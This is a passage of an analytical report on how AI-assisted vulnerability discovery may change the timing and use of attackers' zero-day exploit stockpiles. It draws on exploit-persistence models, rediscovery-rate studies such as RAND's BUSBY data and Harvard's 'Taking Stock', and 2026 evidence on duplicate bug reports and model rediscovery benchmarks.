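With 100 such exploits, holders would carry out about 42 attacks in a period at the higher persistence and 70 at the lower. They attack more at the lower persistence because they expect to lose their exploits sooner and so gain less by waiting, not because they have found new vulnerabilities or become better at attacking.

When AI helps defenders find the flaws that attackers are keeping, persistence falls and attackers use those flaws sooner. An evaluator who saw attacks rise from 42 to 70 might count the increase as uplift, even though only the defenders had used AI. Axelrod and Iliev predicted a similar effect from the growing market for exploits, because persistence also falls as more people search for flaws.

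The increase doesn't last, because hurried holders also run out of exploits sooner. If nobody adds to the 100, the expected attacks are:

| Period | P = 0.98 | P = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 70 |
| 2 | 33 | 41 |
| 3 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 |
| All periods | 189 | 171 |

If holders instead add the same number of new exploits each period, attacks eventually settle about 10% below their old level. A lasting increase therefore suggests new exploits or greater skill, but if attacks surge and then decline, attackers are probably just using their exploits sooner. Each stronger model could lower persistence again and set off another surge, however, so this haste could also explain a year of rising counts.

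### When the count falls as capability grows

AI can also help attackers avoid detection. Suppose it raises stealth from 0.5 to 0.8 while persistence stays at 0.98. The threshold falls to 0.42, and holders of 100 exploits carry out 58 attacks in the first period instead of 42. If the evaluator records only the attacks in which the attacker lost the exploit, the recorded count would fall from 21 to about 12, even though the total number of attacks rose by more than a third.

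With a steady supply of new exploits, the visible count would eventually return to nearly its old level, because defenders can expose each exploit only once. But by then attackers would be using each exploit 4.7 times on average, up from 1.9.

AI may also reduce stealth. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. If defenders can do the same with a few traces of an attack, fewer exploits will survive use. On its own, this would make holders more patient. In the worked example, though, the fall in persistence has a larger effect. At a persistence of 0.80, a holder certain to lose the exploit on its first use would still attack in 54% of periods.

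### The argument that holders would spend their stockpiles

The announcement of Project Glasswing in April 2026 publicly warned attackers holding hidden vulnerabilities that such flaws would soon stay hidden for less time. That month, the forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raised the possibility that they would use their exploits as much as possible before Glasswing's partners patched the flaws. Its author had no substantial background in cybersecurity and posed the idea as a question.

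Analysts at the research firm Forrester were more confident. In *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody's Writing About Yet*, they wrote that governments' stockpiles "are about to be useless" and expected governments to use them to steal data or gain footholds in networks for later. A foothold can remain after the flaw that let the attacker in is patched. Such a rush could be very hard to detect, so the absence of a visible wave of attacks in spring 2026 would be weak evidence against it.

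The forum post also listed reasons to doubt the argument, including that AI may not find the same flaws that attackers value most. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* noted in April that Mythos Preview had found many remotely triggerable Linux kernel flaws but had failed to exploit any of them remotely. This gives holders little reassurance, because a defender can patch a flaw without being able to exploit it. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by September, Google had found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. That makes them look more like the flaws attackers value, but doesn't show that they are the same ones.

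In at least one case, an AI agent probably found a vulnerability that an attacker also knew about. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026), a review of the exploit market, describes a flaw in the database software SQLite that Google's AI agent Big Sleep found in 2025. Google's threat analysts separately judged that someone was preparing to exploit it.

Overlap probably also varies with the software. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, Joyce (2026) expected that Glasswing would harden a few major platforms, while industrial controllers, municipal systems and ordinary business applications would go unreviewed. The program's June expansion narrowed that gap but did not close it. A group with an exploit for a major browser would have had more reason to use it quickly than one with an exploit for an old industrial controller.

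Another objection is that some targets are worth waiting for even at a high risk of losing the exploit. Suppose a use is normally worth 1, but in 5% of periods a crisis makes it worth 100. With w at 0.95 and stealth at 0.5, the threshold is about 25 when persistence is 0.98 and about 5.6 when it is 0.80. The holder waits for the crisis in both cases, although the same drop in persistence caused a rush in the earlier example. Persistence would have to fall below about 0.59 before ordinary uses became worthwhile.

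The post also suggests that holders who expect AI to find new exploits will value their old ones less and feel less urgency to use them. But they would also have less to lose by using them. If R is the value of a replacement after the cost of obtaining it, the threshold becomes w(P − S)(V − R), which approaches zero as replacement gets easier. These holders might not react to Glasswing itself, but they would attack more freely overall. If AI supplied the replacements, the additional attacks would be genuine uplift.

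*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game between a defender and an attacker. In the game, giving the defender a new model before the attacker gets it makes attacks less frequent. This does not contradict the stockpile argument, because the attacker starts with no known vulnerabilities or exploits and so has no stockpile to use.

### Evidence that would decide it

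Haste and uplift leave different traces:

| Evidence | If holders are hurrying | If attackers are gaining from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the exploits | Mostly from before the announcement | Increasingly from after it |
| Software attacked | Mainly platforms under heavy AI review | Also software that few defenders examine |
| Course over time | A burst, then a decline | A lasting rise |

The age of the exploits would be the most direct evidence. An investigator might date an exploit from an earlier intrusion that used it, or from the software versions it was built to attack. The age of the flaw doesn't indicate the age of the exploit, since AI models often find flaws that are decades old. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because holders who expect to lose their exploits and holders who can easily replace them will both attack less valuable targets.

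The comparison also needs a starting date. The forum post points out that holders could have foreseen the change from the previous six months of AI progress, so any rush may have begun before April. In that case, comparing the months just before and after the announcement would understate the rush. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation, but either explanation could account for a change in the overall pace.

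### States, spyware vendors and criminals

Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025 and attributed 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Computer Weekly reports that Google firmly attributed the first use of 15 to commercial spyware vendors, 12 to states and 9 to financially motivated criminals. These figures cover only exploits that attackers used and investigators noticed, so a state with a large stockpile and a high threshold for using it would add very little to them.

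States have the strongest reason to wait, because a war or diplomatic crisis can matter far more than anything in an ordinary year. But they also spy every day. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China conducted routine espionage because its operators expected their exploits to expire soon, or expected many targets not to notice. The same state can therefore use some exploits freely and save others.

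States also differ in what they lose when defenders discover an exploit. Ellis draws on *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, which describes how elite Chinese teams use a vulnerability first and then pass it to less skilled ones, often after defenders have noticed it. In 2021, one Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in the email server Microsoft Exchange two days before Microsoft learned of it, and several others began mass attacks within 24 hours of the patch. Western operators more often treat discovery as the end of an exploit's useful life. Uren (2025) notes in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* that this account rests partly on interviews with security researchers and intelligence officials. If it is right, a single vulnerability can produce a surge of attacks by Chinese groups but only a few by Western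 ones.

Spyware vendors sell several governments access through the same set of exploits, so their business depends on keeping those exploits working. Each customer decides when to attack, but if one attack is discovered, every customer may lose access. Customers therefore have an incentive to attack more often than the vendor would like. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that buyers should now expect a shorter life from any secret exploit for software that AI models search heavily for vulnerabilities. D'Antoine heads an exploit research firm and knows the market, but sellers benefit when buyers feel they must act quickly.

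Criminals who steal card numbers face roughly constant stakes, because one set is worth about as much as the next. Axelrod and Iliev show that when stakes are constant, attackers do best to use an exploit immediately and for as long as it works, since waiting cannot bring a better opportunity. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, a study of two million attack signatures, found that attackers who target the internet at large update their tools slowly and choose easy additions. These attackers may not need a zero-day. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an operator who in August used a few hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws in print-management software, four days after the flaws were disclosed. The campaign compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries.

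A fall in persistence should therefore have little effect on criminals, who already attack without delay, or on states saving an exploit for a rare crisis. It should most affect holders whose opportunities vary moderately, such as spy agencies with a steady flow of targets. A rise in attacks by criminals is better evidence of uplift than an equal rise in espionage, because less of it is explained by attackers using their exploits sooner. Ransomware gangs are a partial exception, since some may wait for a wealthy victim.

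### One holder and one exploit

Several groups may hold the same exploit. The Atlantic Council report concludes that governments can almost never be sure that a capability is theirs alone. If one holder attacks and defenders notice, all the others lose the exploit. A holder who expects the others to attack soon therefore has reason to attack soon too. Axelrod and Iliev's model treats persistence as fixed and leaves out this incentive, and they recommend extending the model to more than two holders.

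Using an exploit can also reveal it to an opponent. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) simulates a government that holds EternalBlue, a real exploit for Microsoft Windows. The government does not attack when its opponent probably lacks a working version, because the opponent could learn the exploit from the attack and use it to strike back. This reason for restraint weakens if AI lets the opponent build its own version without seeing it used.

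Many operations also need several exploits at once. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, used four zero-days. If an operation needs four exploits and each has an independent persistence of 0.98, there is a 92% chance that all four survive a period. If each has a persistence of 0.80, the chance falls to 41%. A small improvement in defenders' ability to find flaws could therefore make waiting much riskier for complex operations than for simple ones.

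Keeping an exploit also costs money, because each software update may break it. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million set of exploits that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. Such costs encourage attackers to use exploits sooner. But a discovered attack may reveal who was responsible and expose similar exploits, which encourages attackers to wait.

The model's fit to past cases is not a strong test, because Axelrod and Iliev inferred stealth and persistence after the events. They also used China's 2010 cutoff of rare-earth exports as an analogy, and when it did not fit the model, they concluded that China had acted too early. *Assessing the Intentions and Timing of Malware* (Maheux, 2014) also classified malware by stealth and persistence, but it covered only eight samples.

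An evaluator has to estimate both probabilities from outside for real exploits. Axelrod and Iliev used the average duration of zero-day attacks, 312 days, as their benchmark for stealth, which probably understates it because the average leaves out undiscovered attacks. For persistence, they relied on early measurements of how often researchers independently found the same browser flaws, which suggested a value close to 1.

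## Estimating hidden stocks from rediscovery rates

Persistence, the chance that an unused exploit still works a period later, depends largely on the rediscovery rate, which is how often somebody else finds the same flaw. An evaluator can use this rate to estimate how long an unused exploit is likely to last, and from that how many such exploits attackers hold at any moment. The rate also gives some idea of how much different groups' stockpiles overlap, because anyone who can find and report a flaw could instead keep it secret.

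Two studies from 2017 provide much of the evidence, and they seem to disagree. RAND researchers examined secret exploits and reported that outsiders found 5.7% of them in a year. A Harvard team examined reported bugs and at first put the figure at 15% to 20%. The RAND data end in March 2016 and the Harvard data in 2017, so both show how long secrets lasted when people searched with conventional software tools, before AI discovery of vulnerabilities.

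### A private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private research group, given the pseudonym BUSBY, had collected between 2002 and 2016. They treat the collection as a stand-in for a sophisticated state's stockpile because some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments and governments used many of its products. RAND obtained the data through a research contact, and the data excluded another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

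Three analysts spent a week reading the exploit code and its documentation. For each exploit, they tried to establish when BUSBY found the flaw, when the exploit first worked reliably, and when, if ever, an outsider made the flaw public. To find the last date, they searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. They counted a flaw as public even if someone had described it only as an ordinary error.

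| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Secret, in software that its maker still updates | 66 |
| Secret, in software that its maker has abandoned | 13 |
| Made public by outsiders | 75 |
| Made public by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Blocked in newer versions by an unrelated change to the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart report that about 40% of the exploits became public over the 14 years, or 36% without the eight that BUSBY disclosed itself. Neither figure measures the chance that outsiders find a given flaw within 14 years, because most of the exploits were much younger than that. For example, outsiders had at most about three years to find a flaw that BUSBY found in 2013.

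BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. It finished 71% of its exploits within 31 days, although one took 955 days. Exploit developers interviewed by Ablon and Bogart said that finding a suitable vulnerability generally took longer than writing the exploit. For a group this skilled, the number of usable vulnerabilities it finds in a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of exploits it adds, though about 14% of the entries never got beyond a basic demonstration.

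### Lifetimes that have not ended

An evaluator who averages only the exploits that outsiders have already found will underestimate how long exploits stay secret. Suppose outsiders find five exploits after one year each, while five others are still secret after nine years. The average for the five found exploits is one year, but the average for all ten is at least five.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, avoids this error by counting each exploit for as long as it was observed. Ablon and Bogart applied it to 127 exploits with known discovery dates. Each was either still secret in maintained software or had been made public by outsiders.

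The calculation can be done year by year. Outsiders found 26 of the 127 exploits in the first year after BUSBY did. Another five were less than a year old when the data ended, so each counts as half an exploit for that year. The first-year loss is 26 out of 124.5, or 21%, which leaves 79% still secret. In the second year, outsiders found 10 out of an effective 92.5, or 11%, which leaves 71% of the original exploits still secret. Continuing in this way, Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of exploits became public within 1.51 years, half became public within 5.07 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.53 years.

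The average life is harder to estimate because some exploits were still secret when the data ended, and only three had been observed for nine years or more. Ablon and Bogart extrapolated by assuming a constant hazard, meaning that a secret is equally likely to come out at any age. Outsiders had found 63 of the exploits over roughly 435 years of combined secrecy, a hazard of 0.145 a year. The estimated average life is 1 ÷ 0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8.

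A constant hazard simplifies the RAND data, in which the yearly loss was 21% in the first year and averaged about 11% after that, perhaps because outsiders found the easy flaws first. They still found 37 of the 96 exploits that entered a second year, and the estimated share still secret fell from 79% after one year to 33% after eight. These figures contradict Errata Security's *The NSA 0day debate* (2017), which argues that a flaw nobody rediscovers in its first year will probably never be rediscovered.

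Errata Security also argues that secret exploits are far more likely to become obsolete than to be rediscovered. In BUSBY's collection, outsiders had found 75 exploits and code changes had blocked only 21. But the developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed agreed with Errata Security that code changes end most exploits. The estimate of 6.9 years covers only discovery by outsiders, so the average working life of an exploit is shorter.

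Ablon and Bogart also looked for features that might predict a long life, such as the type of flaw or whether the source code was public. None made a statistically significant difference, but with only 63 discoveries the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### Why 5.7% a year does not fit a life of 6.9 years

At a constant hazard of 0.145 a year, which corresponds to an average life of 6.9 years, the chance that outsiders find an exploit within a year is 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%. A 5.7% chance would imply an average life of about 17 years. The published figures of 6.9 years and 5.7% come from the same collection, but Ablon and Bogart calculated them differently.

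The lower figure comes from dividing the 14 years into one-year windows and calculating what share of the stock became public in each. Each calculation used the whole stock except exploits that had become public before that window. The median yearly share was 5.76%. With 90-day windows, the median was 0.87%.

The stock in this calculation included exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those in abandoned software and those of uncertain status. In a typical year, secret exploits in maintained software made up only about 48% of the stock. Counting only those and the exploits that became public that year gives a yearly loss of roughly 11%, close to the rate in the survival analysis after the first year.

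The median also gives little weight to the worst years. If yearly losses over five years were 2%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 24%, the median would be 5% but the average would be 8%. Ablon and Bogart's yearly shares had a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, which is larger than their median.

The 5.7% figure helps estimate how much of a mixed stockpile to discard in a typical year, but it is wrong for estimating how long a new exploit will last. For the model of attack timing, the hazard gives a yearly persistence of about 0.87. Using 5.7% instead would give 0.94 and make holders look more patient than they are.

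### Bugs that two parties reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used vendors' and open-source projects' records of vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. The study counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two independent parties reported it, which in practice had to happen before a fix became public. It included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where it first used every recorded flaw and later only those of medium severity or above.

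The first version appeared in July 2017. Its abstract, which Schneier (2017) posted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, described more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and reported that 15% to 20% were found at least twice within a year. The rediscovery rate within 60 days was 13.9% for Android and 12.57% for Chrome. Android's rate rose to more than 21% within 120 days.

The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to the Chrome figure on the blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) because the team had counted merged records in Chrome's bug tracker as rediscoveries. By that method, 468 of 3,397 records had duplicates. Herr and Schneier conceded the error in Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get*. Google's automated testing system had generated many of the duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and Schneier lowered the overall range to 10% to 15% but maintained that rediscovery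 was more common than earlier research had suggested.

They then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and published a revised paper in October:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
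| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Between the two versions, Herr, Ablon and colleagues reported a Chrome rate of 6.2% in conference slides. Their Chrome estimate went from 14% to 6% to 11% within about three months as they changed which records they included and what they counted as a duplicate. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious of small differences between published rates.

The revision also dropped a suggestion that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The team had reached that figure by combining its original rates with an outside estimate of the National Security Agency's (NSA) stockpile. The revised paper acknowledges that no public research has established how government-held vulnerabilities differ from others, so the rates may not apply to them.

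Other errors make rediscovery look rarer than it is. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only one team, so the dataset misses one of the best-known rediscoveries. Also, when a vendor's own staff find a flaw first, the vendor may fix it without recording later reports from outside.

Risk Based Security (2017), a company that maintains a vulnerability database, examined Microsoft's credits and found a problem that could inflate the rediscovery rate. One researcher appeared to have received credit for the same flaw through two separate reward programs, which would look like a rediscovery in a simple count. The company published its own Microsoft dataset to show how easily the choice of data can bias such statistics.

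### Why the two studies differ

The studies track rediscovery over different periods. RAND's period starts when BUSBY finds a flaw and can last more than a decade. Harvard's starts when someone first reports the flaw and effectively ends when the vendor publishes a fix, because there is little reason to report a flaw after that. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The rate levels off partly because fixes end the observation, so the one-year figure doesn't show how often people would rediscover a flaw that stayed secret all year.

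Suppose every vendor took three months to publish a fix and that 12.7% of flaws received a second report in that time. If the chance of a second discovery stayed constant, 42% of flaws left unfixed for a year would be found again. The true figure is probably lower, since second reports may cluster when several people examine the same new code or use the same testing tool.

The flaws also differ, because BUSBY selected vulnerabilities it thought worth exploiting, whereas the Harvard data include serious flaws that may never have been exploitable. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs that pay people to report bugs. Duplicate reports were less common in its most severe category (16.9%) than in the next one down (28.1%). If the most valuable flaws are also harder to find, a carefully chosen stockpile should last longer than a sample of reported bugs would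 suggest. The type of software may matter too, since the Harvard data come from open-source code and about 60% of BUSBY's exploits were for closed-source products.

The studies also count different events. An exploit may depend on several vulnerabilities, and Ablon and Bogart counted it as lost if outsiders found any one of them. Herr and colleagues counted individual vulnerabilities and relied on vendors to recognize when two reports described the same one.

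The results are closer if an evaluator compares only newly found flaws. Outsiders found about 21% of BUSBY's exploits in their first year, near the Android rate and above the Chrome rate. Herr and colleagues strongly disputed RAND's figure of less than 1% within 90 days. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a rate for new finds with RAND's rate for a whole stock, which includes many old exploits and some for abandoned software.

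### What neither study can see

Both studies detect a second finder only if that person tells someone. If a foreign intelligence service had found one of BUSBY's vulnerabilities and kept it, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the exploit as secret. Their figures measure overlap between a private group and the public. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that overlap between two private groups could be higher or lower. It could be higher because such groups may use similar methods and look for similar flaws, or lower because they may stop searching a product once they have a few exploits for it. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that others found its vulnerabilities less than once a year, but the team could hardly have known about finders who stayed quiet.

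The observation equation applies to rediscovery rates too. Suppose rivals and honest researchers together rediscover 40 of a group's 200 exploits in a year, and only half of those discoveries become public. The recorded rate is 10%, but the true rate is 20%. Exploits that only rivals have rediscovered remain usable, so secret rediscovery increases the number of attackers who know about a flaw without shortening the time it can be exploited.

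Critics of the RAND study have mainly objected that its data are secret. Risk Based Security points out that outsiders can't check the results, as do Herr and colleagues, who add that the sample is small. Risk Based Security also notes that Ablon and Bogart probably lacked the date when the second finder discovered a flaw. They did use publication dates, so 6.9 years is the average time until a flaw becomes public, and another party may have found it well before then. The collection belonged to a group that built exploits, not, as the company suggests, to defenders who had caught exploits on their own network.

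Ablon and Bogart warned in the report that their results apply only to similar collections. Aitel was more positive, writing in CyberSecPolitics that the RAND data matched the "gut feeling" of every vulnerability researcher. That is some evidence for a low rate of public rediscovery, but researchers' experience, like the data, misses rediscoveries that stay private.

### From lifetimes to stocks

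If a group finds new exploits at a steady rate and loses them at a steady rate, the size of its stockpile settles at

stock = yearly finds × average life

Suppose a group finds 20 exploits a year and keeps each for an average of 6.9 years. Its stock is then 20 × 6.9 = 138 exploits. Twenty finds a year is realistic for one skilled group, since BUSBY averaged about that many from 2006 to 2011. The confidence interval for average life gives a stock between 108 and 177. An evaluator who mistakenly derived average life from the 5.7% figure would estimate a stock of about 340.

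The average life in this formula has to account for every way an exploit can be lost. If code changes destroy exploits at a further rate of 0.05 a year, the combined rate is 0.195, which lowers the average life to 5.1 years and the stock to 103. Attacks that expose an exploit would lower the stock further.

Now suppose that AI triples the group's finds to 60 a year, while defenders use AI to find the same flaws sooner and cut the average life to 2.3 years. The stock is 60 × 2.3 = 138, exactly what it was before. The table compares this with cases where AI helps only one side:

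| Case | Yearly finds | Average life | Stock after one year | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 6.9 years | 138 | 138 |
| AI helps only the attackers | 60 | 6.9 years | 175 | 414 |
| AI helps only the defenders | 20 | 2.3 years | 106 | 46 |
| AI helps both | 60 | 2.3 years | 138 | 138 |

When AI helps only one side, the stock takes years to reach its new level. An evaluator who applied the formula one year after AI tripled the attackers' finds would estimate 414 exploits when the group had only 175.

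### Which quantity to report

An evaluator measuring uplift should report yearly finds, because the stock can stay the same even when AI increases them. Suppose AI helps both sides, and the group finds 60 new exploits a year instead of 20. If it would still have found 20 without AI, the uplift is 40 exploits a year. But the group also loses 60 exploits a year instead of 20, so its stock stays at 138. Yearly persistence drops from 0.87 to 0.65, which would lead many holders to attack sooner. If those attacks exposed more exploits, the stock would fall below 138 even though yearly finds had tripled.

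The size of the stock, by contrast, shows how many exploits a group could use at once in a war or crisis. An evaluator who reports it should give the date of the estimate and the average exploit life used to calculate it.

Short-lived finds also add little to a stock. Suppose half of the original 20 yearly finds last one year on average and the other half last 12.8 years. The average is still 6.9 years and the stock is still 138, but 128 of those exploits are long-lived. If AI adds 40 finds a year that each last only a year, yearly finds triple while the stock rises by 29%, to 178. Someone who examined the stockpile would see mostly long-lived exploits and could easily underestimate how much AI had added.

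Rediscovery data provide only the average life, so the evaluator needs another source for either the stock or the yearly finds. If a leak revealed a stock of 138, for example, the evaluator could divide it by the average life to get the yearly finds. But if AI had cut the average life to 2.3 years and the evaluator still used RAND's 6.9, the estimate would be 20 finds a year instead of 60, and the evaluator would miss the whole increase.

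## How AI changes the overlap between finders

AI could shorten the time that flaws stay secret by leading more people to the same ones. If thousands of searchers run the same few models on the same code, an attacker who uses those models may know about many of the flaws that honest finders report. If results instead vary between models, or between runs of one model, attackers could know about flaws that nobody else has found. The evidence comes from duplicate reports to software maintainers and from experiments on rediscovery, and neither includes finders who don't report what they find.

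### Duplicate reports in 2026

In a message that Willison (2026) reposted in April, Willy Tarreau wrote that the Linux kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but five to ten a day since early 2026. Most of the recent reports were correct. Duplicates arrived daily, which Tarreau said "never happened before".

Later that month, contributors to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, debated whether coordinated disclosure still made sense. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question, so maintainers should treat flaws found with AI as already public. Clemens Lang of Red Hat added that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, when the finder and vendor keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. The kernel maintainer Greg KH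 reported that duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix (*Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026).

In May, Bagnall (2026) roughly estimated in the thread that perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files between computers, were being reported more than once. That is well above the 12.7% in the Harvard team's pre-AI data, though the software and the counting differ. Invalid reports to Samba did not seem to overlap, so agreement between finders is some evidence that a flaw is real. Tal, Kloos and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security company's test in which models scanned the same small JavaScript programs five times. Of the known flaws that the models found, 85% turned up in all five runs, compared with 14% of their other reports, some of which may have been real flaws missing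 from the company's reference list.

ROI AI (2026), writing to the thread from a sales address, had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of a project's flaws were reported twice and the rest once, a quarter of the reports would be duplicates, and the chance of finding none in a dozen would be about 3%. The project probably had a lower duplicate rate than Samba, unless its maintainers had not finished checking.

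Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained in May of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. According to new kernel documentation, also quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI are often found by several researchers on the same day. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat such bugs as public. These statements show that duplicates became common but don't include a rate.

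Duplicate rates are hard to compare when a project pauses its intake of reports, because a pause gives more people time to find a flaw before anyone fixes it. Duplicates can then rise even if finders' methods stay the same. By late May, the data-transfer tool curl was receiving four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, quoted by Willison. The project stopped accepting reports for all of July, and Stenberg expected more duplicates than usual when it reopened. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws but gave no duplicate count.

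A case from October shows how hard it is to tell whether attackers are among the finders. Three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the embargo ended, as Lbath and colleagues note. The Hacker News identifies the finders of this flaw and a related one as OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Calif, and reports that details leaked two days before the planned disclosure. The attackers may have learned of the flaws from that leak. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. However, OpenAI could not rule out that an attacker had found them earlier and kept quiet.

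### More searchers or more similar searchers

Duplicates also become more common when more people search, even if any two searchers are no more alike than before. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits.

Suppose each searcher has an independent 1% chance of finding any given flaw (an invented number). With ten searchers, about 4% of the flaws that anyone finds have more than one finder. With 26 searchers, about 12% do. The duplicate rate nearly triples even though each searcher's chance of finding a given flaw that another has found is still 1%.

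An evaluator who wants to know whether AI makes finders more alike should measure how many of the flaws one finder discovers are also discovered by another. A software project could calculate this from the reports it receives if it recorded who sent each one and which tool they used. It would need to exclude reports that aren't independent, such as a second report of the same flaw by the same person or a report based on someone else's leaked work.

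### Two experiments on rediscovery

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how many searches they ran. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether inexpensive models could rediscover 95 flaws in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They work for AISLE, a security company whose own AI analyzer had found all 95. They gave ten models the vulnerable files and ran each model on each flaw four times, with and without a short briefing that a model had generated about the code beforehand.

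The best model rediscovered 65 of the 95 flaws over its four passes. With the briefing, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. A single pass found, on average, 68% of the flaws that the same model found over all four. A second person who asks the same model the same question will therefore miss some of the flaws that the first person found, though Bachmeyer's advice to treat AI finds as public may still be a sensible precaution.

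Using different models found slightly more flaws than rerunning the best one. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model. All 40 passes with the briefing, four from each of the ten models, found 84 flaws combined.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found much less overlap. They chose six flaws that public evidence linked to Claude Mythos Preview. The flaws were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and the video library FFmpeg. Three models, again given the vulnerable files, each made three attempts at each flaw. Only six of the 54 attempts identified the right flaw. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw three times and an FFmpeg flaw twice. A Claude model found the FreeBSD flaw once, and Kimi K2 found none of the six.

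| | Simecek and colleagues | David and Gervais |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 95 | 6 |
| Language | 45 in C, 26 in PHP, 24 in JavaScript | All in C |
| Attempts per model and flaw | 4 in each condition | 3 |
| Findings allowed | Up to 5 per pass | 1 per file |
| Scoring | An AI judge | The researchers |
| Best model's total | 65 of 95 | 2 of 6 |

Programming language explains much of the gap. In the AISLE test, the median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws and 63% of the PHP flaws but only 31% of the C flaws. GPT-5.5 found two of six C flaws over three attempts, or 33%. The models also did worse on C when Simecek and colleagues compared only authorization and authentication flaws, so the type of flaw matters less than the language. Simecek and colleagues suggest that a C flaw often depends on state built up across many parts of a program, so the evidence may lie outside the files given to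 the model.

Some of the Mythos-linked flaws may still be unusually hard to find. GPT-5.5 was a leading model, while the AISLE test used small or inexpensive ones, the best of which found 62% of the C flaws. The tighter limits could also explain the difference. A model could submit only one finding per file, so submitting a plausible but different problem used up its chance to report the target flaw. Each stage of the work was also limited to 30 tool calls and 15 minutes. Six flaws are too few to separate these explanations.

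A model scored as missing the target may still have found a real flaw. The three models submitted 53 candidates, mostly suspicious code elsewhere in the same files. If some of those were genuine flaws, different searchers could be finding different vulnerabilities in one file, which would let attackers keep their finds to themselves. David and Gervais did not establish how many were genuine.

Two of the paper's models were also old. The paper lists its Claude model as Opus 4.7, but the identifier it gives belongs to a model from May 2025, and the Kimi identifier dates from July 2025. The low total is therefore weak evidence about how often models from late 2026 would agree.

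The AISLE result has its own biases, which probably make rediscovery look easier than it is. An AI analyzer had already found all 95 flaws, and the test's scanner is structured like another of the company's tools. The flaws were public, so some models may have seen them in training. Nobody checked the AI judge's decisions by hand, and the judge came from the same developer as several of the models.

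In both experiments, the finders also did not have to choose where to look. Suppose two groups each independently choose half of a program's files to examine, and each finds 60% of the flaws in those files. The second group would find only 30% of the first group's flaws, rather than 60%, because it never opens half of the files that contain them. This difference shrinks as scanning gets cheaper and groups can afford to search every file.

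### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, works with two finders:

total flaws = first finder's flaws × second finder's flaws ÷ shared flaws

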